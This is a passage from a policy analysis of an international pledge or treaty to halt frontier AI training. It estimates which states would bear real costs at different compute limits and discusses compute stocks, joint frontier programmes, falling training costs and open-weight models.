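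Treaty members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. The treaty would also define red lines for dangerous research and set a penalty for crossing each one. Penalties would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. Members would impose them together so that no country faced retaliation alone. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence, on the theory that sufficiently dangerous AI research amounts to an armed attack.

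The treaty would take effect once its members had 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. These thresholds are meant to keep members from provoking a superpower while they are still too weak to influence it. As the group grew, outsiders would lose more trade by staying out. Eventually one superpower might join, isolating the other.

Even if every state without AI capacity signed this treaty, they would fall far short of the GDP threshold for bringing it into force. CNAS calculates that the 67 countries in its index produce 90 per cent of the GDP outside the United States and China. Those two produce a little over two fifths of world GDP, so the remaining 125 or so countries, which have no project, produce about 6 per cent. The European Union and India could narrowly pass both the GDP and population thresholds by themselves, with about 21 per cent of world GDP and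 23 per cent of world population.

The 125 could not exert much pressure through trade either. They make no advanced chips, so they have none to withhold. They could stop buying AI services, but if spending on AI were proportional to GDP, a developer would lose about 6 per cent of its revenue. A company whose revenue doubles every year would regain that in about a month. Poor countries probably buy less AI than their share of GDP suggests, so the real loss would be smaller. Some could withhold minerals, such as the tantalum that the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda supply for electronics, but manufacturers use little of it and could stockpile it. A general embargo would usually hurt the small country imposing it more than the large country it targeted.

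A coalition that just passed the thresholds would have more influence, but that company would still lose only about four months of growth if a fifth of the world economy boycotted it. The coalition's strength would depend on its members' industries, which the thresholds don't measure. If it included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, it could restrict the supply of chips and the machines that make them, but a coalition of the same size without any supplier state could do little except refuse to buy.

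The right of self-defence would have no practical value for most members. Few governments would agree that AI research is an armed attack, and a small state that used force against the United States or China on that basis would risk disaster.

Retaliation is the most serious practical problem. Washington and Beijing could threaten members one at a time and offer each a reward for leaving. The designers have suggested heavy penalties for defectors, but a government that depends on American weapons or Chinese trade might prefer to accept the penalties. The designers also acknowledge that pressure works best early, because a superpower that believed it was close to superintelligence might tolerate complete isolation for a while. The plan therefore needs supplier states to take large risks soon, and states without capacity can offer them little besides population and diplomatic support.

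### Paying for empty pledges

Once signatures from states that would give up nothing have some value, those states can ask for something in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members help with peaceful nuclear technology. CSIS points out that states with no interest in nuclear weapons gladly joined, because they received this help and international approval without changing their plans.

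The money need not be a serious problem. Paying 125 states $10 million a year each would cost $1.25 billion annually, about 0.2 per cent of what four American companies together planned to spend in 2026. That might be a fair price for closing possible refuges for frontier AI development.

A more serious worry is that if a treaty pays states to cancel AI projects, a government can announce one just to be paid for cancelling it. Something like this happened under the Kyoto Protocol, which let chemical plants in China and India earn carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms when they make a refrigerant. Some plants appear to have made extra refrigerant to have more of the gas to destroy. AI plans are even easier to inflate, since a government can announce a national data centre without buying any chips.

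Payment in hardware could create the problem the treaty is meant to prevent. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor Canada supplied. A gift of 1,500 H100s would cost about $47 million and let a state with no previous capacity train a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit in the MIRI draft, in 90 days. Access to models that run in another country would be safer, although the supplier could withdraw it.

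Treaty money would achieve more if it paid states for work instead of for abstaining from frontier AI. Customs officers who record chip imports and engineers who check unusually large electricity connections would be useful even in a country that has never trained a model. A government would also find it hard to claim their salaries by inventing an AI project.

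## How many states would bear a real cost

Outside the United States and China, about 125 countries have no government AI project that a pledge could stop, and many of the other 67 only adapt foreign models. Between two and nearly twenty states would lose something real, depending on the limit the pledge sets and whether it covers data centres and chip supply as well as a state's own models.

### Countries with a large model

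Epoch AI keeps a database of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit in the MIRI draft. Training one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) sorts the models by where their developers work. In August 2026 it listed Hong Kong and 19 states: the United States, Canada, China, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Russia, Ukraine, Poland, Bulgaria, Finland, Germany, Switzerland, France and the United Kingdom.

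The true number is at least 20, because the 19 exclude India, where both of Sarvam's open-weight models passed 10^23 FLOP. India is probably missing because the data for 2026 are incomplete. Some of the 19 may be included because of other countries' work. Bulgaria's best-known model, BgGPT, adapts an open-weight model from Google, so if the database includes the original training run, most of the compute counted for BgGPT was Google's. Britain's inclusion doesn't prove that it has a domestically owned lab working at that scale either, because the method ignores who owns a lab.

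Databases of this kind also miss models that developers never release or describe too vaguely to include, and narrower databases miss more. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 were notable enough for the group's main database. Rankings based on notable models can also mislead about size. In MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, South Korea has nine notable language models from 2025 and Europe has six, but the South Korean models with published figures took at most about an eighth as much compute as Mistral Large 4.

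Far fewer countries appear at 10^25 FLOP. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models at or above that level. American companies made 26, Chinese companies four, the French company Mistral two and the Saudi oil company Aramco one. Six of the American models came from Google DeepMind, so Britain would rank ahead of China if models were counted by where the laboratory is based instead of where its owner is.

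Surprisingly, Aramco's model, Metabrain, took an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, several times the likely total for Humain's largest Arabic model. Epoch AI based this low-precision estimate on the 250 billion parameters and 7 trillion "data points" that Aramco announced. The estimate could be far off if a data point is not a token.

Many other entries are uncertain too. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores, and in trials this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Epoch AI could not confidently place another 22 models above or below the threshold.

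### What each state has trained and could train

Each cell in the table shows first whether a domestic lab has trained a model of that size, and then whether a single site known to be running could do so in 90 days. That takes about 370 H100-equivalents at 10^24 FLOP, and the number grows tenfold with each further column. A frontier run in late 2026 means 1 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP. "No" means that the known cases fall well short, and "unknown" means that missing figures could change the answer.

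| State | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 | Frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes | probably / yes |
| China | yes / yes | yes / yes | unknown / yes | unknown / unknown |
| France | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / unknown | no / no |
| South Korea | yes / yes | no / probably | no / unknown | no / no |
| Japan | yes / yes | unknown / yes | no / unknown | no / no |
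| UAE | yes / yes | no / yes | no / unknown | no / no |
| Saudi Arabia | probably / yes | unknown / probably | no / unknown | no / no |
| Switzerland | yes / yes | no / yes | no / no | no / no |
| Canada | probably / probably | unknown / unknown | no / unknown | no / no |
| Israel | probably / yes | unknown / yes | no / unknown | no / no |
| India | unknown / yes | no / yes | no / unknown | no / no |
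| United Kingdom | unknown / yes | no / yes | no / unknown | no / no |
| Germany | unknown / yes | no / yes | no / unknown | no / no |
| Nordic countries | unknown / yes | no / probably | no / unknown | no / no |
| Singapore | unknown / probably | no / unknown | no / unknown | no / no |
| Malaysia | no / yes | no / probably | no / unknown | no / no |
| Taiwan | no / probably | no / unknown | no / unknown | no / no |
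| Netherlands | no / unknown | no / unknown | no / unknown | no / no |

The British row leaves out Gemini because an American company owns DeepMind. If Gemini counted, Britain's training answers would match the American ones.

The last column is the most reliable, even though nobody outside the companies knows how large a frontier run is. The largest training run with a public estimate is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. No run of 10^27 FLOP was publicly known when RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters about one. But the hardware for one has existed for at least a year. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could perform roughly 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 to 100 days, equivalent to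 about 70 GPT-4 runs.

A site outside the United States and China that could handle a frontier training run would be hard to overlook, because even the smallest run in the frontier range would draw almost 300 megawatts on Nvidia's GB300 chips. If frontier runs were no larger than Grok 4's, the answers in the column would still be the same today, but the first phase of Stargate UAE could change one of them as soon as it opened.

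The answers for China are less certain, because outsiders may have missed a site larger than Huawei's at Horinger. It is also unclear whether a Chinese developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. In February 2025, xAI's Grok-3 became the first model that Epoch AI put above that level. The group projected about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and some of them could well be Chinese.

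The 10^26 column has so many unknown sites because a cluster of 37,000 H100-equivalents is easy to miss. It needs about 15,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and 30 megawatts. Epoch AI's list of the world's largest AI data centres had more than 60 sites in July 2026, three of them in China. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the listed sites accounted for about 27 per cent of deployed AI compute. The rest was at sites too small or too obscure for the list.

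CNAS lists a government cloud service in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, enough for about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That disclosure alone shows that the UAE could pass 10^25 FLOP without Stargate. However, Oracle runs the service, and the chips are also needed for other work.

Disclosing training compute would be just as useful. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that companies know how much compute they used for each model and could publish it immediately. There is firm evidence that seven states have trained models with more than 10^24 FLOP: the United States, China, France, South Korea, Japan, the UAE and Switzerland. Whether Saudi Arabia, Canada and Israel have also done so depends on how many tokens their developers used, and for India it depends on how much reinforcement learning Sarvam did. The developers could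 disclose each of these figures in one sentence.

### Four versions of the pledge

A state bears a real cost if the pledge would stop something it does or has funded plans to do. The count therefore includes some states that have never trained a large model and leaves out others that have the chips to train one but no known plans to do so.

| What the pledge covers | States with a real cost | Who enters |
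|---|---|---|
| Domestic labs' models, limit of 10^27 FLOP | 2 | United States, China |
| Domestic labs' models, limit of 10^24 FLOP | 12 | France, South Korea, Japan, UAE, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Canada, Israel, India, United Kingdom |
| The same, plus training by foreign companies on a state's soil | 14 | Malaysia, Norway |
| The same, plus supply of chips and chipmaking equipment | 17 | Taiwan, Netherlands, Germany |

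Even the first count is slightly generous, because it includes China, which may not have trained a model above 10^27 FLOP. China is included because its companies are spending enough to reach that level. If the pledge also covered people working for foreign laboratories, Britain would be the third state, since DeepMind's researchers in London help to train Gemini.

The number of states affected rises unevenly as the limit falls. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would add South Korea and Japan, whose governments have funded clusters that could exceed it. France's Mistral has trained a larger model than any developer in either country, but this limit would probably not affect it for another year or two. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would add France, as well as Britain, where Ineffable Intelligence has raised enough money for a training run above that limit. It might also add Saudi Arabia, Canada and Israel,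 but their developers have not published the figures needed to tell.

The other states enter the count by 10^24 FLOP, where the chips for a run cost about $12 million. Many governments and start-ups can afford that, so the count is both higher and less reliable. Russia probably belongs on the list. In 2025 the state-controlled bank Sber released an open-weight model that activates 36 billion parameters for each token. Its training would have passed 10^24 FLOP after 4.6 trillion tokens, fewer than developers normally use for a model of that size. Germany, Finland, Poland and Australia could also have a project near the limit. The count is at least 12 if the Saudi, Canadian and Israeli estimates are right, and the true number could be 15 or more.

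Counting foreign training adds less to the number of states than to the cost for some of them. The UAE is already on the list for its own models, which are cheap, but a ban on hosting foreign training would put billions of dollars of equipment at risk, even with a limit of 10^27 FLOP. The full Stargate site, with a projected 2 million H100-equivalents, could pass that limit in about 16 days.

The count includes Malaysia and Norway because foreign companies rent, or have agreed to rent, large numbers of chips there. Other host countries may also qualify. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites University of Oxford researchers who found data centres suitable for advanced AI in 32 countries and none in more than 150 others. That makes 32 a rough upper limit on the count, at least for now. Most of the 32 are not in the count because companies seldom reveal whether they train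 large models at a site or only serve users from it. Sweden and Finland are the most likely additions.

Counting announced projects would make the list longer. Europe 2031 found plans for 3.6 gigawatts in Canada and 2.5 gigawatts in Brazil, all in projects of at least a gigawatt. Canada is already on the list because of Cohere. Brazil would join it if investors had committed money to its projects and the tenants planned to train models there, but neither is clear.

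The supply count depends on what qualifies a country as a supplier. Liu and Turobov divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements, and most industrial countries have a place in it. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one involves production in Switzerland. Vietnam has four positions on its territory and one held by a Vietnamese company. If any position were enough, the count could approach the 47 countries and territories in their study.

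It makes more sense to include only states whose refusal other states could not soon make up for. Of the three critical AI chip parts that Epoch AI tracks, Taiwan's TSMC provides advanced wafers and packaging, and South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory. The Netherlands, Japan and Germany qualify because chip factories need their machines, chemicals or optics. South Korea and Japan were already on the list for their models, so this adds only Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany.

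Supply costs don't depend on the training limit, so a negotiator who raised the limit to spare smaller countries would not reduce those costs. Even with a limit of 10^27 FLOP and no rule on hosting, a pledge that covered supply would place a real cost on seven states: the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Germany.

### Different kinds of loss

Each state counts as one in the totals, but the losses would differ greatly. France would be restricting Mistral, a working company with its own models, chips and customers. The loss would begin when the pledge took effect, and if Mistral's research team broke up, lifting the pledge later would not bring it back. Other governments would lose too. CNAS finds that, among sovereign AI projects that disclose which open-weight model they build on, Mistral's models are the most common choice after Meta's Llama. The projects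 using Mistral's models could keep the ones they have, but they would get no stronger ones from France.

In the Gulf, most of the loss would be rental income and idle equipment. Chips no longer used for training could run models for users instead, and another government could in principle pay for the remaining loss. The Emirati government could also keep using much of what it has bought for its own needs. Abu Dhabi's cloud service, which has a budget of $3.54 billion, exists mainly to run public services, and a limit on training would still allow it to do so.

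Britain would lose much less money, but its loss would perhaps be harder to reverse. Google could move the Gemini work to California and keep most of its value, but Britain would lose the tax revenue and future company founders. If the pledge ended after ten years, Google would not be obliged to bring the work back, whereas France could hope that a French company would resume where it had stopped.

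South Korea would mainly lose a public programme, and the size of the loss would depend on when it made the pledge. In early 2027 the government would have to abandon a plan, but two years later it would be left with 10,000 expensive chips and angry private investors. Japan's Noetra is in much the same position.

India would lose little that it has funded. It values the right to build later, which doesn't count as a cost here but may be the hardest of these concessions to buy. Money can compensate a landlord, but India would also want a say in the rules. Ranking states by the money at stake would put the UAE near the top and India near the bottom, but India could be harder to persuade.

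### Whether two signatures are enough

Some people argue that only Washington and Beijing need to sign, and they are nearly right about what gets built now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers five of the leading frontier developers. American companies own all five, and the developers closest behind are Chinese. None of the other 15 states in the widest count could remove a frontier developer, though Britain could make Google move one.

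The gap between what a pledge would cost the state and how much it would affect frontier AI is widest in France and the Netherlands. A French pledge to cap training at 10^24 FLOP could ruin the best AI company outside the two leading countries without delaying the frontier by a week. The Dutch government could renounce large models at almost no cost, but doing so would have no effect. Only a promise about ASML's machines would matter, and it would be expensive. Switzerland, Canada and Israel are closer to the French case, while Taiwan is an extreme version of the Dutch one.

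A supplier's promise would also affect the two leading states unequally. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States. If the suppliers acted before the United States and China had agreed, Beijing would have reason to see the promise as another American export control.

The claim is weaker as a prediction of whether a halt would last. Scher and colleagues' draft gives the American and Chinese governments nearly all the power, but they write that a halt must extend to all countries. They expect a coalition led by the two to bring in the others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by sanctioning those that refuse.

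That might work, because Washington already has leverage over many foreign projects. More than three fifths of the sovereign AI projects in the CNAS index have a disclosed foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve an American company. The United States could therefore obstruct about half of the projects by restraining its own companies, without any other government's consent. It could also pressure ASML and TSMC through the American parts and software they use.

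Pressure of this kind is better at stopping new projects than at controlling chips already in place. Inspectors would still need permission to enter data centres in France or the UAE, and chipmakers in Taiwan would have to open their production records. At least six states besides the two leaders would have to cooperate for a halt to be secure. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could show where new chips go and refuse to supply outsiders. France, the UAE, South Korea and Japan have, or will soon have, enough chips for a developer to start catching up. The case for including Taiwan and South Korea is firm, since almost every AI chip passes through one or both. Whether the UAE belongs on the list depends on how much of Stargate gets built and whether G42 owns the chips.

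A state can bear the cost of a halt in frontier training without agreeing to it. If the United States and China stopped, SK Hynix would sell less memory and SoftBank's shares in OpenAI would lose value, even if South Korea and Japan had refused to join. South Korea and Japan would therefore have a reason to sign that is unrelated to their own models. If they joined, they could ask for compensation or a seat on the council. Otherwise, they would bear much of the same cost and have no say in when the halt ended.

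## What could raise the number

A pledge that covered only domestic labs and set a limit of 10^27 FLOP would require a real sacrifice from only the United States and China. Other states could join that group by building a frontier model together. Cheaper training and open-weight models could give many states capabilities that only the leaders have now, without bringing any of them to the frontier.

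### A shared frontier model

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that mid-sized economies could train frontier models if they worked together. The paper, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has 29 authors, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. It doesn't list member countries, but uses the term "AI bridge powers" for countries that have researchers, data and computers but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. Most of the computers it mentions are European, and its main comparison uses the G7 without the United States (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom).

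The economic argument for training a model jointly is that the cost of training doesn't depend on how many people use the model, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. Ten countries that split one training run equally would therefore each save nine-tenths of the training cost. The countries would also share expensive data, such as expert-labelled examples, and concentrate the work in a few central laboratories, somewhat as CERN does for physics.

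The partnership would need to attract researchers too. Of the 100 most-cited people in machine learning, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China, and Abecassis and colleagues think that good salaries and a public mission could bring many of them home. That may be optimistic, because the 87 include people who have long worked for American companies, and a researcher can write highly cited papers without managing a large training run.

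The blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the leading cluster's hardware will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. Abecassis and colleagues warn that these projections are unreliable, and the cluster figures already look too low. A site the size of Colossus 2 would cost $23 billion to $36 billion, based on Epoch AI's cost estimates for Stargate UAE. Even if a fifth of that went on buildings and power equipment, the hardware would cost at least three times the projection for 2026.

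Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents of compute in October 2025, while the United States had 1,079,000. They took both figures from Epoch AI's list of known clusters, which misses most of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had more than 2.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI*.

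The table gives a rough count for late 2026, in H100-equivalents. It includes only known machines that governments or domestic companies control, since a coalition could not simply take over chips that belong to Microsoft or Google.

| Likely member | Running or delivered | Funded or planned by about 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | up to 32,000 | 70,000 |
| Germany | 24,000 | unknown |
| Japan | 21,000 | 190,000 |
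| India | 14,000 | up to 25,000 |
| France | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| United Kingdom | 5,000 | 105,000 |
| EU gigafactories | none | up to 1.75 million |
| Total | about 107,000 | about 2.2 million |

The partnership fails the test on today's hardware. Even if all its existing machines could work as one, they would complete about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, at most a third of the compute for a frontier run in late 2026. The machines are also thousands of kilometres apart and in use for other work.

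The planned machines would raise the total to about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, ample for a frontier run today. But four-fifths of the planned capacity depends on the gigafactories. The European Commission invited bids for up to seven of them in July 2026. A German data centre typically takes three and a half years from approval to operation. At that pace, a gigafactory approved in early 2027 would open in mid-2030. If frontier runs kept growing at the recent rate, each would by then need at least 20 times the compute the whole pool could supply.

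Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is more pessimistic about funding. Five American companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, and Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers could approach that sum "dollar for dollar". It recommends a narrower programme for uses such as hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care who controls the system. Even that would probably take several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most plausible European and national funds could supply only tens of billions.

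A coalition would not need to match all that spending to train one good model. Abecassis and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for much less. Mistral's later results are less encouraging, since Large 4 is well behind even the best Chinese open-weight models. Brookings expects Washington to object, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip licences. The draft American letter to its AI partners warns against "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations, and Brookings notes that this wording could cover a coalition of allies with no link to China.

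A coalition that included the United States would avoid that problem. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes a loose, American-led network of democracies that would build data centres and secure the supply chain. In its financial model, which compares a 100-megawatt data centre across ten countries, a one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. The paper therefore recommends that governments speed up permits and grid connections instead of offering subsidies.

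This coalition would create more states that host compute than states that develop AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that a host doesn't automatically control the models that foreign companies train on its soil, but they think hosts could gain influence like that of oil exporters, because shutting down even a few per cent of the world's compute would hurt. Their argument seems right for services people use every day, but it is less convincing for training, since developers can usually move a training run to another country.

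The Oxford plan would change the count much more. If ten states each owned part of a frontier programme, the number that would give up something substantial by renouncing training at 10^27 FLOP would rise from 2 to 12. A pledge by one member would remove only that member's contribution, so a treaty would have to bind the whole partnership. The Carnegie plan would leave the count of states with frontier developers at two, but more host states would lose a lot from a ban on foreign training.

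### Falling training costs

A state can also reach today's frontier without much more hardware if it waits for better algorithms. Estimates of how fast they reduce the compute needed vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a two- to sixfold reduction a year, while *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper, cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead compares the capabilities of models of different ages trained with similar compute. On its scale, the yearly gain ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units, with a median of about 0.4.

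Suppose a state has promised never to train above 10^25 FLOP. The time until it can match a late-2026 frontier model is

years = log(compute needed today ÷ limit) ÷ log(yearly reduction factor).

For a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today, the state needs a hundredfold reduction in the compute required. At a threefold reduction each year, that takes log(100) ÷ log(3), or about 4.2 years. The table gives the dates for both ends of the likely range for a frontier run.

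| Yearly reduction | Matches a 10^27 FLOP model | Matches a 3 × 10^27 FLOP model |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | mid-2033 | early 2035 |
| Threefold | early 2031 | early 2032 |
| Sixfold | mid-2029 | early 2030 |
| 60-fold | early 2028 | spring 2028 |

The later dates may be more realistic for a state that can only do small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements save proportionally more compute in large runs than in small ones. It attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such changes, the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. A rate measured at the frontier could therefore overstate what a state gains at 10^25 FLOP. If the state's true rate were twofold instead of threefold, it would need two to three more years.

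Ten states already have a known site that could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and several others probably do. If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, any of them could have the equivalent of a late-2026 frontier model by the early 2030s without buying more chips, provided it had the necessary skills and data and could keep its machines running.

None of them would have caught up with the frontier if the leaders had kept going. If frontier training runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, as they have recently, they would use at least 330 times as much compute by early 2031 as they do now. The leaders would benefit from the same better algorithms, so their compute advantage over the limited state would grow from 100-fold to at least 33,000-fold. Growth may well slow before then. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*,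 finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even if training runs grew only that fast, the gap would exceed 4,000-fold.

For safety, a model's absolute capability can matter more than how far it trails the frontier. If a model is good enough to help terrorists make a virus, the existence of a better model in California does not make it harmless. Better models may improve defences, but a halt would stop that improvement too.

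If training comes to need less compute, a treaty could lower its limit each year, which would increase the number of states with something to give up. A limit that started at 10^27 FLOP and fell threefold a year would reach 10^24 in a little over six years. On the present count, the number of such states would then rise from 2 to 12, even if none of them had expanded its plans. If the limit fell 60-fold a year, the same change would take less than two years. Barnett adds that limits on compute would stop working altogether if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model, and doubts that anyone could reverse algorithmic progress once it had happened.

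### Open-weight models

A state that downloads a good model doesn't have to wait for training to become cheaper. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the leading closed ones, though the gap can be larger for particular skills. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American tests of Kimi K3 that included 41 recent flaws in V8, the program that runs web-page code in Chrome. The best closed models ran code of their choice in about 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the break-in once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

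Running such a model takes very little hardware compared with training it. Barnett puts the top open-weight models at around one terabyte, which would fit in the memory of 13 H100s. The MIRI draft lets owners keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities, so a state could run a near-frontier model without showing the machine to an inspector. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as fast as its raw compute, so a limit set in H100-equivalents allows more use of a model as chips improve.

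Further training is also affordable. A state with 1,000 H100s, which cost about $31 million in 2025, could perform 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. That is enough to train a model that activates 50 billion parameters per token on 9 trillion more tokens, nearly as many as SK Telecom used to train A.X K1 from scratch. The state could teach the model its language and laws, improve its programming through reinforcement learning, or train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The state probably couldn't overtake the leaders in general ability this way, but it could make the model much better at one task it cared about.

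This creates a loophole in a pledge that covers only training from scratch. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP, and a state downloads a model that a foreign company trained with 10^26. The state adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of its own and, without breaking the pledge, has a far more capable model than it could have built under it.

Negotiators could instead count the original training towards the limit, but then even a small translation project would be illegal, because the model was over the limit before the state began work on it. The MIRI draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training is a better solution. It would allow the model described above to be trained on about 330 billion more tokens, which is plenty for adapting it to a new language but less than 4 per cent of what the 1,000 chips could process. The state would still have a capable model, and further training is only part of the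 risk.

Open-weight models may even reduce the number of states with something to renounce. Brookings observes that cheap Chinese models weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model. A government that cancels its own project and downloads Kimi ends up with a more capable system and less to give up under a pledge. A Chinese promise to stop publishing weights could therefore limit other states more than their own promises not to train models.

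Such a promise could also raise the number by giving governments a reason to restart their own projects. Countries might restrict model releases even without a treaty. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to oppose the release of models that could help with weapons, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future Chinese models. Copies already downloaded would keep working but fall steadily further behind newer models.

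### The growing American share

Most new hardware is going to the country that already has the most, which received 78 per cent of it in the first half of 2026, according to 何. Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American cloud companies increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025.

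The other states could gain many more chips even as their share of the world's compute falls. If the United States takes 78 per cent of new compute throughout 2026 and China takes 10, the other states get 12. With 2.6-fold growth, the world's stock would rise from 22 million H100-equivalents to about 57 million. Liang's figures imply about 44 million in July, so growth could be faster. Even at the slower rate, the other states would add about 4 million, doubling their stock, while their share fell from 18 to 14 per cent.

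Middle powers are therefore falling further behind the frontier, even as they become more able to reach any fixed level of training compute. This trend makes a third frontier power less likely, but a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP will affect more states every year. Europe is unlikely to change this soon. Even in Europe 2031's hopeful scenario, in which Europe triples its share of world compute to 15 per cent by 2031, most of the extra capacity arrives from 2030 onwards.

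### Cheaper now or later

If the limit is low, a pledge would be easier to obtain now, before South Korea, Japan and Saudi Arabia have built their large projects. A pledge is less urgent at a limit of 10^27 FLOP, because most states will remain below that limit for years and the option to compete may lose value as the leaders extend their lead. The main exception would be a shared programme like the Oxford plan, which would be much easier to stop before it was founded.

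A pledge made now would also be more useful to the governments that want it than one made later. Most of the world's AI compute is still in relatively few large data centres, and Barnett argues that once chips have spread widely, it may be impossible to find enough of them. He also points out that a state can't prove it has deleted every copy of a dangerous model. His paper comes from MIRI, which campaigns for a halt, so it can be expected to favour early action, but the point about copies is hard to dispute. If the pledge came after such a model existed, inspectors would have to watch the small clusters that could run it as well as the large ones that could train it.

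For the state making the promise, the best time to make it is less clear. Its promise would be worth far more after an American and Chinese halt than it is today, so a government that expects such a halt has a reason to wait, and perhaps to buy chips first. Barnett expects some states to stockpile chips if they think a ban is coming. Abecassis and colleagues count a stronger negotiating position among the benefits of building a frontier model.

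Waiting is risky, though, because the United States and China may never stop, in which case nobody will offer anything in return for the promise. If they do stop, they may cut off a reluctant state's chip supply instead of offering it something for its consent. That threat would be most effective against states that had not yet stockpiled chips.

A conditional pledge could suit both sides better. A state would sign now, but the limit would bind it only once the United States and China had both stopped. Until then it could keep training and would only have to register its chips and let inspectors check the list. The treaty could base any compensation on the chips registered at signing, so that buying more would not raise the payment. The state might still refuse to stop when the limit took effect, especially if its own developer had done well in the meantime, but the other members would at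 least know where its chips were.
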